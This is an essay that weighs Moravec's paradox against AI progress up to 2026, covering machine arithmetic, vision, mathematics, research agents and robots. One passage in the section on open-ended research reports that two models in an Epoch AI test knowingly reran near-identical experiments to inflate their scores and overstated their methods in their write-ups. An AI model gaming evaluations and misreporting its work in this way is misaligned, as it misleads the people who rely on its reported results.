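*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses performance on the same puzzles to compare their relative difficulty for people and AI models. The puzzles came from five families: arithmetic, mazes, rook puzzles, Minesweeper and Sudoku. Averaged over the families, the correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. Some of the figures for individual families are very uncertain. For GPT and people on Sudoku, the estimate was 0.17, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.32 to 0.58.

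Among puzzles of one kind, such as Sudoku, those that are harder for people are usually harder for machines too, as Erdil would expect. But even if Sudoku puzzles had the same order of difficulty for a machine as for people, the machine could still be far better at Sudoku than at walking. Moravec's observation is about such gaps between kinds of task, and no study has measured them on a representative sample of tasks.

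### Rules, feedback and data

Even if machines did match people at reasoning earlier than at perception and movement, this might be due to the tasks or the machines, in which case we would learn little about people from it.

AI's early successes in reasoning came in closed domains, such as chess, where the rules are fully stated and the results can be checked. Open domains, such as legal argument, lack these features. Narayanan points out that Moravec praised STRIPS, a 1970s planning program that solved problems such as how to stack blocks. Programs of this type manipulated symbols according to exact rules and broke down when the real world did not fit those rules. Reasoning in an open domain also takes common sense, which, as Narayanan notes, believers in the paradox class as easy for people and hard for machines.

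Moravec's evolutionary explanation and the closed-domain explanation both predict that machines would master chess before everyday vision, because chess is recent and closed, while recognizing objects in a kitchen is old and open. The explanations differ on two other tasks, and both tasks favour the closed-domain explanation. Legal argument is recent but open, so Moravec's explanation suggests that machines should have managed it early, while the closed-domain explanation suggests the opposite. Chess programs reached the world champion's level in 1997, when no program could argue an ordinary court case. Measuring an image's brightness is perceptual but follows an exact rule, and it has always been easy for machines.

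Feedback gives learning programs a further advantage in closed domains. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but nobody can quickly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments for a program. Narayanan suspects that this lack of feedback limits reasoning in people as well as machines, and that medical reasoning is similarly limited by how much anyone knows about medicine. If so, these limits would not come from biology.

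Feedback cannot explain the successes of the 1950s, because the arithmetic and logic programs of that time did not learn. Movement also provides feedback. A person who reaches for a cup knows within a second whether the grasp worked, and a robot could detect this just as quickly. But a robot can practice only as fast as its arm moves, while a chess program can play as fast as its processor allows.

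The same programs also depend on training data. Erdil attributes differences in performance between AI systems to computing power, data and algorithms. He expects machines to take over a task sooner if they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. People record their reasoning in proofs, court judgments and computer code, and a program can train on millions of these. There is no comparable record of walking, and robot developers are short of data. A network trained on text would therefore learn to discuss geometry before it learned to walk, even if natural selection had refined both abilities equally in people.

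The written record is uneven partly because people cannot put some skills into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. A programmer can code long division from a school textbook, but nobody can write down the steps they use to recognize a friend's face. Programmers who tried to write vision programs by hand therefore had no description to work from, while networks that learn from labelled pictures don't need one.

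This explanation overlaps with Moravec's. Minsky thought people were least aware of what their minds do best, and perhaps long selection makes a skill run smoothly enough to escape notice. But being unaware of how we do something doesn't show how well we do it. Recently invented work also involves plenty of unspoken know-how. Schaal found more of it in better-paid jobs, and selection is very unlikely to have prepared people to run a logistics department. So programmers could fail to copy a skill because its best practitioners can't explain it, even if evolution never optimized it.

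### Research effort and the case of vision

Narayanan regards the paradox as mainly a statement about what AI researchers find worth working on. Their choices certainly affect the order in which they solve problems. Talented programmers worked on chess for half a century, and few people would have spent that long on a program that folds towels.

Neglect does not explain vision well, however, because researchers had worked on it since the 1960s. Narayanan gives a better explanation. The main ideas of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. Object recognition improved dramatically only around 2012, when researchers trained such networks on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once.

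Narayanan uses this history as a warning that progress on a supposedly hard problem can come quickly. It also partly supports Moravec, who had said all along that vision needed much more computing than reasoning programs did. If the ideas were ready before the processors were, a lack of computing power held machine vision back. But a task may need a lot of computing even from a system that does it badly, so the delay doesn't show that human vision is close to the best possible.

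### Hardware made for arithmetic

Engineers designed digital computers to do exact arithmetic, so it's no surprise that arithmetic was the first thing they did well. Bier and colleagues contrast them with brains, which are slower and much noisier. Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long calculation unreliable. Brains compensate by doing many things in parallel and by judging how similar one thing is to another.

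Judging by similarity is a poor way to apply an exact rule. Some people who can define "even number" correctly still call 798 odd, apparently because it seems less typical of even numbers than 400. But the same kind of processing helps six-month-old infants learn to tell cats from dogs. If Bier and colleagues are right, people are weak at arithmetic because of how the brain processes information.

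Artificial neural networks offer a way to test whether computers' early success at arithmetic came from their hardware. A large language model runs on chips that multiply accurately, but those multiplications run the network and don't directly answer the user's arithmetic question. The network receives the question as text and has to produce the digits of the answer one after another, using what it learned in training. If the early success came from the hardware, a language model should lose much of that advantage.

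Language models become less accurate at multiplication as the numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59 per cent on three-digit multiplications to 4 per cent on four-digit ones. Newer models can handle larger problems. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) measured the size of a problem by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8 = 64. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped to half at a score of about 69, and the older GPT-4o's at about 53.

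Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to falter only around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with one zero in each. It produced at least ten times as much text as the other models and took over an hour on sets of problems that they finished in minutes. It probably did so well because it wrote out its working, as a person would on paper.

Balter and colleagues also presented the same problems to models in pictures and in speech. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, even in formats where they often got the product wrong. Perception was easier than arithmetic for these systems, the reverse of what Moravec saw in 1988.

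Models also make mistakes in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer, using 100 random sums at each length. Every model that didn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made errors at 20 digits. Nearly 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes came from misaligning digits or mishandling a carry when a column added up to 9 or 10.

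The carrying errors looked like independent slips. If a model has probability *p* of slipping at each risky column, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each of 30 risky columns, it would get about 74 per cent of sums right. Bier and colleagues describe the same weakness in brains, where small errors add up over a long calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write and run short programs. Its remaining errors came from failing to use a program or from copying the result wrongly.

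The best language models have since become able to do long multiplication. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave models seven multiplications, five times each. A June 2026 update reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that one in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounding error, so it is uncertain whether models improved on it. That product is also famous, so it may appear in the training text.

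### Why networks find multiplication hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them *aᵢ* and *bⱼ*. The digit of the answer in place *k* is then

*cₖ* = (*sₖ* + *rₖ₋₁*) mod 10,

where *sₖ* is the sum of all products *aᵢbⱼ* with *i* + *j* = *k*, and *rₖ₋₁* is the carry from the place to the right. The rightmost digit depends on one product. In a multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends directly on four products and, through the carry, on six more.

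Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole answers. It learned the digits at the two ends of the answer, then stopped improving on those in the middle. A twelve-layer network did no better. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that larger language models also struggle with the middle digits.

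The two-layer network was large enough to represent a solution, but the usual training failed to find one. The same design reached 100 per cent accuracy without writing any steps when the training examples at first included the written working and the researchers deleted a little more of it in each round. It learned to store products of pairs of digits in its first layer and retrieve them in its second. Training the network to predict the running sum as well as the answer produced 99 per cent accuracy.

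Small networks may also need to write down every step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a model that worked out all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly but then had to add them in one step, and answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. Patil and colleagues found a similar limit in seven models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. All of them could add up 12 products of single digits, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. They attribute this to the transformer design itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at multiplying ten-digit numbers, which involves 100 such products, suggests that writing out enough steps can get around the limit.

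A different layout of the digits can make multiplication easy to learn. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, wrote numbers in binary and put the product of each pair of digits in its own cell of a grid. A network with 321 parameters then updated every cell based only on its neighbours, and repeated this until nothing changed. It trained for 15 seconds on numbers of up to six binary digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. The grid supplied the digit products, so the network only had to learn to shift, add and carry. Transformers given the same grid failed on numbers longer than those they had trained on.

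A transformer can add long numbers with very few parameters. Papailiopoulos maintains a contest to find the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The contest separates networks that learned their parameters from those with parameters set by hand, since a hand-set network shows only that a transformer can do addition. Two AI coding agents began by training networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that designed a network with five parameters in an eight-minute run costing $1.05. The network got all 10,010 test sums right.

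### What this implies about human arithmetic

An exact adder can therefore fit into a tiny part of a neural network, but very large networks trained on general text have often failed to form a reliable one. The brain also seems to have ample room for a calculator yet lack one. Language models have no evolutionary history, so evolutionary neglect cannot explain why they are bad at arithmetic. If networks that learn from examples tend to be bad at exact calculation, people might have been bad at it even if evolution had selected for reasoning for a long time.

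This makes poor arithmetic weaker evidence that selection has left human reasoning unrefined. Suppose someone gives that hypothesis even odds, and thinks people would be bad at arithmetic with probability 95 per cent if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. Learning that people are bad at arithmetic raises the probability of the hypothesis to 83 per cent. But if people would be bad at arithmetic 80 per cent of the time even with well-refined reasoning, the probability rises only to 54 per cent. The percentages are illustrative, but any explanation that makes poor arithmetic likely in both cases weakens the evidence.

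The resemblance between people and language models has limits. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues found that it adds more accurately when the length is a multiple of three. Nothing similar happens in a brain, so people and models may fail at arithmetic for partly different reasons, which would make models a less useful guide to human failures. Evolutionary neglect may also still partly explain why people lack a calculating circuit, though it isn't needed to explain why a general-purpose network calculates badly.

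Language models can also reason well but be weak at arithmetic. Bie and colleagues note that AI systems that make mistakes in long sums have won medals in international mathematics competitions and helped to prove new results. Some human mathematicians are also slow at mental arithmetic.

### Comparisons that still tell us about people

A calculator has hardware made for its task, follows exact rules and doesn't need to learn. Any of these could explain why it beats a person, so the result is weak evidence about how well the person's brain works. A robot's failure at a household job is equally weak evidence if the robot had little training data, because it might have succeeded with more.

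When a machine does worse than people despite having the advantages, that is better evidence of a human strength than the fact that machine vision came late. Erdil argues that current AI systems use at least as much computing power as the brain and far more data, so wherever they still do worse, the brain must have better algorithms. Learning from a few examples is the clearest case. Bier and colleagues observed in 2019 that the best learning programs might need millions of examples to tell cats from dogs, while young children learned the difference much more efficiently. The comparison is imperfect, since children watch cats move and can touch them, whereas the programs saw flat pictures, but it is still evidence of a human strength.

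Machines that do well with fewer resources are also informative. Chess networks that choose a move without searching ahead don't depend on fast, exact calculation the way chess engines that search do, so hardware made for arithmetic doesn't explain their strength. Their small computing needs are therefore still good evidence that people use computing power wastefully during a game, though not that people learn chess inefficiently.

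The other explanations matter least for estimating headroom, or how far human performance could be surpassed. If a program that needs little computing power plays better chess than any person, then better chess is possible with that much computing power, whether the program is strong because of exact rules, feedback or half a century of effort. The same is true of other closed domains where machines have surpassed people. In open domains, such as law or running a company, people often don't agree on how to score the results, so it is much harder to tell how far the best human performance falls short of what is possible.

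## Vision, language and mathematics: the order in which machines caught up

If Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right, machines should match newer human abilities before older ones. Animals have recognized objects by sight for hundreds of millions of years, and primates have told faces apart for tens of millions. Language is perhaps a few hundred thousand years old. Written arithmetic goes back about 5,000 years, mathematical proof about 2,500 and chess about 1,500. So machines should have mastered arithmetic, chess and research mathematics first, language next, and the recognition of objects and faces last.

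Each date below is the year a machine first did about as well as people on a well-known test. Using a different test would move some of the dates by several years.

### Seven abilities and their dates

ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in 1946, could multiply about 350 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second. A person takes several minutes to do one such multiplication on paper.

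In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by 3½ points to 2½. People no longer play serious matches against chess computers because, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, the computers always win.

The decisive advance in object recognition came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned from 1.2 million of them, then had to name the main object in new ones, with 1,000 categories to choose from and five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best team.

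Most earlier programs looked for features that researchers had designed by hand. The Toronto network slid small filters across the image and passed the results through further layers, eight in all. Training adjusted about 60 million numbers until the first filters picked out edges and patches of colour and the later ones responded to combinations of these. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games.

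The human score came from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who missed 5.1 per cent of 1,500 photographs after practising on 500 others. A Microsoft network reached an error rate of 3.57 per cent in 2015. The contest suited machines, since more than a hundred of the categories were dog breeds, and a second person who had practised less missed 12 per cent. Differences between error rates this low also mean little, because about 6 per cent of the labels in one part of ImageNet are wrong or ambiguous, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 455*.

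In 2014, Facebook's face-recognition system DeepFace was 97.35 per cent accurate at determining whether two photographs showed the same person, on a standard set of pictures of public figures. People scored 97.53 per cent when shown only the cropped faces and 99.2 per cent when shown the whole picture. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63 per cent in 2015.

In 2016, a Microsoft speech recognition system got 5.9 per cent of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then had transcribers work more carefully and measured a human error rate of 5.1 per cent. Microsoft's next system matched that rate in 2017.

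**Fluent language, 2020–25.** In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a program that translated some sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. People involved expected to solve machine translation within three to five years, but it took about sixty. The first plausible date for fluent writing is 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote news articles of about 200 words that readers could tell from human ones only 52 per cent of the time. Conversation is harder to fake. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program and then decide which was which. GPT-4.5, when instructed to play a character, was chosen as the person 73 per cent of the time. ELIZA, a simple program from 1966 that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, was chosen 23 per cent of the time.

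According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for only the top human experts. Fortune (2026) dates the change to mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Results in research mathematics followed in 2026.

### How well the order fits

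| Ability | Approximate age | Machines matched people | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | Hundreds of millions of years | 2015 | Learned network |
| Recognizing faces | Tens of millions of years | 2014–15 | Learned network |
| Transcribing speech | A few hundred thousand years | 2016–17 | Learned network |
| Fluent language | A few hundred thousand years | 2020–25 | Learned network |
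| Arithmetic | 5,000 years | 1946 | Purpose-built circuits |
| Research mathematics | 2,500 years | 2026 | Learned network |
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1997 | Hand-written program |

Suppose we sort these abilities into three age groups, from oldest to newest: objects and faces, then speech and language, then the three formal skills. The evolutionary explanation predicts that, in each of the 16 pairs of abilities from different groups, machines should have matched the newer one first. It is right about eight pairs, which is what we would expect from tossing a coin. Those eight pairs compare arithmetic or chess with one of the four older abilities. It is wrong about the other eight because machines matched research mathematics after everything else, and speech and language after objects and faces.

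The score depends on which tasks are included, consistent with Narayanan's criticism of task selection. Moving speech transcription to the oldest group, because hearing is very old, changes the score only from 8 out of 16 to 8 out of 15. Adding housework by robots, an old kind of skill that machines have yet to match, would raise it from 8 out of 16 to 13 out of 21.

All eight correct predictions involve arithmetic or chess, the two closed domains that engineers mastered with special circuits or hand-written rules. Among the five abilities that learned networks mastered, the prediction fails for all eight pairs, because the networks caught up on the old abilities first and the recent ones last. Arithmetic was also late for general-purpose networks. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) recalled in September 2026 that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers.

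One possible reason is that neural networks do best at tasks people do quickly. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Recognizing a face takes much less than that. Ng's rule describes the years around 2016 better than Moravec's paradox does, but it was out of date by the time language models could write essays.

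Later networks also had far more computing behind them. A 152-layer network of the kind that won the ImageNet contest in 2015 does about 11 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, to process one image. Learning from an image takes about three times as much work as processing it, and training goes through 1.28 million images some 120 times:

11 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.28 million × 120 ≈ 10¹⁹ operations.

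OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, or 30,000 times as many as a network had needed to learn to name objects. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of thirty. So networks learned to name objects with a tiny fraction of the computing a brain does in that time, but to write fluently they needed an amount near the lower end of Erdil's range. If we measure difficulty by computing, naming objects was much easier for machines than writing, even though it is a far older ability.

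Moravec's defenders can fairly reply that naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of seeing, and that his standard in 1988 was a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Erdil compares language with robotics instead of image recognition, and argues that it is unsurprising for fluent chatbots to arrive before autonomous robots because language evolved recently. That comparison mostly fits what has happened. But if the explanation covers only the parts of perception that are still hard for machines, its defenders need a way to identify those parts before machines have been tried on them.

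### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the model's method to disprove another major conjecture. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939.

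On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that it took 88 hours.

The same unreleased model then worked through a list of 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of them. The papers fully solve 63 per cent of the 372, which is about 234 problems or 6 per cent of the original list, and solve special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent of the 372 there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. One of the computer-checked papers ruled out exceptions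 to the Riemann hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they might have existed.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* quotes a joint statement by the organizations behind Lean and its main library that they have "full confidence" in it. Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, describes about six weeks of intense work in which Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and Claude later found several of the crucial steps. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

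Lists of solved problems can mislead, because some problems stay open only for lack of attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems went from "open" to "solved" on one public list between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had settled some of them years earlier. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) addresses this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

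Most of the results are also not counterexamples, the kind of result a fast computer could find by trying cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure, 21 per cent, for the OpenAI papers.

### Whether this makes reasoning cheap

This only partly matches what Moravec expected. Programs did become superhuman at a kind of reasoning, but the reasoning programs he had in mind in 1988 were symbolic ones such as STRIPS, which ran on computers far weaker than the brain. No program of that type came close to doing research mathematics. The systems that did were very large neural networks trained on a great deal of human writing, including the work of earlier mathematicians.

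Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results used between $100 and $1,000 of computing. Erdil puts the brain's raw speed at about that of a single H100, a graphics processor for AI. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each result took 50 to 500 hours of H100 time. The model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given. If failures used as much computing as successes, each success took roughly 500 to 5,000 hours, or three months to two and a half years of a mathematician's working time.

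Navier–Stokes was far more expensive. Port estimates that it took about 10,000 AI agents (copies of the model working on their own) and cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity. At the same price per processor-hour, $10 million buys five million processor-hours, as many hours as a person would work in 2,500 years.

These are upper limits, because prices include profit and processors running language models spend much of their time waiting for data. The limits may also drop steeply, as they did in chess. For now, though, they are far above what chess needs. On the same estimate of the brain's power, an engine can play at Kasparov's level with about a fifteen-millionth of that power. So the early success of programs at chess and arithmetic with little computation was not a good reason to think that reasoning in general needs little.

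Human mathematicians also seem inefficient on these problems. Many had worked on them for decades, whereas the typical successful run used the equivalent of about three hours with a model that anyone can pay to use.

### What machines still see badly

Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. In one example, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model must list, in order, the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on one try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

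Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. The 73 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions involved pictures, since it would be no more than their share if three-quarters did. The finding about longer reasoning is better evidence that visual perception is a separate weakness, because more reasoning doesn't recover a detail the model failed to perceive.

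Other tests show a much wider gap. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 17 kinds of task, each with five items, that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions or tracing a path through it. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, got 9 of the 85 items right and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which had just found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, got three items right.

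*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turned tests that psychologists use on people into a benchmark for models. GPT-5.5 again came first, scoring 55.9 per cent in a field of 39 models. Models did well at remembering what they had seen but badly at picturing how shapes fit together or turn in space. On one very easy test, where guessing would score about 3 per cent, most models scored between 30 and 60 per cent. People who can do that test at all get nearly everything right, so the models were probably solving it in a different, less reliable way.

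The people who build such tests don't choose questions at random. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, contains 2,876 visual questions on which models were consistently weak, and it includes only tasks that people can easily do. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong. This is a small-scale case of Narayanan's sampling problem. The tests show that machines lack some ordinary visual abilities, but they don't measure how much of vision is missing. The gap is also likely to change. Google notes that models improved a lot on its exam in the six months before publication, and the models in the test of active looking are older than the best ones of December 2026.

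The evidence in this record that best fits Moravec's paradox comes from July 2026, when one model settled a conjecture that had been open since 1939 but failed 82 of 85 visual puzzles that people find easy.

### Open-ended research

Mathematics has an advantage over most research because a correct proof can be recognized as correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of less clear-cut work, in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

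GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after a correction for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real progress. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, knowing that this would inflate their scores. Rerunning has this effect because every training run involves some luck. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve centred on the old average, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above it. Both write-ups also overstated how new and useful the methods were.

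The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score among the models, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Implementation was therefore also a bottleneck, in addition to finding the right idea.

A second study gave agents questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors review what the agents produced. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, presents the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had six days each, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but were bad at dropping an approach that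 wasn't working. Neither spent half its budget. Two papers are a very small sample, and each reviewer had already answered the question themselves, which may have made them stricter.

Results were similar for more routine work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

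Some mathematicians see the same limit in their own field. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a professor with 45 years' experience argues that AI could not have come up with compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans, because someone first had to ask the right question. This is an opinion, and nobody can rerun the discovery to test it, but it points to the same distinction between answering a well-posed question and deciding which question is worth asking.

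### Two predictions

On 27 December 2024 Erdil used the evolutionary picture to list the work that machines should automate earlier than the rest of the economy.

The first item on Erdil's list was abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. This prediction was strikingly right for mathematics but has been only partly right so far for AI research, where agents run experiments but are bad at designing projects. The second item, software engineering, also holds up well. Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems, and that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. Erdil also listed art that needs no bodily skill, such as novels and music. AI systems now produce a great deal of both, but this prediction is hard to assess without an agreed way to grade a novel.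 Erdil predicted that AI would make senior managers more productive without replacing them, and it is too early to tell whether he was right.

The other side of Erdil's list had jobs that need fine perception and dexterity, such as car mechanic, plumber and surgeon. People still do nearly all of that work in December 2026, and the ranking has held up well over two years.

It is less clear how much credit the evolutionary theory deserves. A week before Erdil's article, OpenAI had announced o3, a model that made large gains in mathematics and programming, so anyone extending the trend would have put both near the top. Erdil's method also counts the supply of training data, which is plentiful for code and scarce for plumbing. And the theory groups mathematical research with chess, as abilities evolution did little to optimize, but doesn't explain why mathematical research took machines almost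 thirty years longer.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". This was accurate at the time but not strictly a forecast, and Narayanan added that a breakthrough could come the next day.

In mathematics, one came within months. A defender could say that a stated conjecture with a checkable proof is a closed domain, so the claim about open domains still stands, and the studies of AI research do support that claim. But Narayanan's example was scientific research, and few people in January would have called the Riemann hypothesis a narrow problem like chess.

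Narayanan also suggested that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, because the things that limit human reasoning, such as slow or unreliable feedback, limit machines as well. Mathematics is a difficult case for that argument. Human mathematicians had the same rules of proof and the same literature as machines and, in recent years, the same proof-checking software, yet they resolved at most four of the 100 most-discussed problems in any one year. More than a lack of feedback was holding them back. Narayanan's explanation remains plausible for law and medicine, where answers are harder to check.

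## Robots: running, grasping and household work

Robots are no longer bad at everything physical, though people who think Moravec's paradox still holds usually point to them. Robots now run faster than any human, and driverless cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet in November 2026, none of nine leading AI models could get a simulated robot to put laundry in a washing machine. Machines have advanced at very different rates in locomotion, driving and handling objects, so each is separate evidence about which human abilities evolution optimized.

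### Running

Tiangong Ultra, a robot, won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). At the next games, on 25 August 2026, a robot ran it in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) adds that the robot then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Tiangong Ultra won the final a day later in 8.64 seconds, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*.

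Teams usually train running robots in simulation. A neural network receives the angles of the robot's joints and the tilt of its body, and many times a second it sets a new position for each joint. At first these positions are random and the robot falls over. A scoring rule rewards forward speed and penalizes falls and wasted energy, and training makes the movements that scored well more likely. Falls do no damage in a simulator, and one graphics processor can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, so a few hours of training can contain years of practice. Programmers also vary the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the grip of the floor from copy to copy. A network that works across all these versions has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose properties never exactly match the simulation.

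This works because a floor is easy to simulate. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler than most robot tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that walked well on almost every surface until it encountered a very high-friction carpet. Its makers then bought a lot of carpets.

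Walking also needs surprisingly little computing. In 2021 researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground in about twenty minutes. Their network had roughly 300,000 parameters and chose joint positions 50 times a second. With two operations per parameter, that comes to

300,000 × 2 × 50 = 30 million operations per second,

or 30 MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. This is less than half of what Stockfish 8 needs to play chess at Kasparov's level. The network didn't have to recognize anything or decide where to go, but keeping a body upright and moving is one of the oldest jobs that nervous systems do. By Moravec's own measure, it looks about as cheap as chess.

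A robot beating Bolt is weaker evidence about the brain than it looks, because speed also depends on motors and legs. The builders of a rival robot, Lightning, lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres before the games. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told ABC News that the fall at the finish raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

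### Driving

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had analysed more than 270 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Driving is a recent invention, but it relies on the old abilities of seeing and moving through a changing scene. Automated driving may have come before automated housework because the physical part is simpler. A driver controls only steering, acceleration and braking, and tries to avoid touching anything. A kitchen robot has to handle objects constantly, and they can move, bend or break when touched.

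Drinking, fatigue and phone use cause many human crashes but don't affect the software, so the crash figures do not show that its vision is better than a careful person's.

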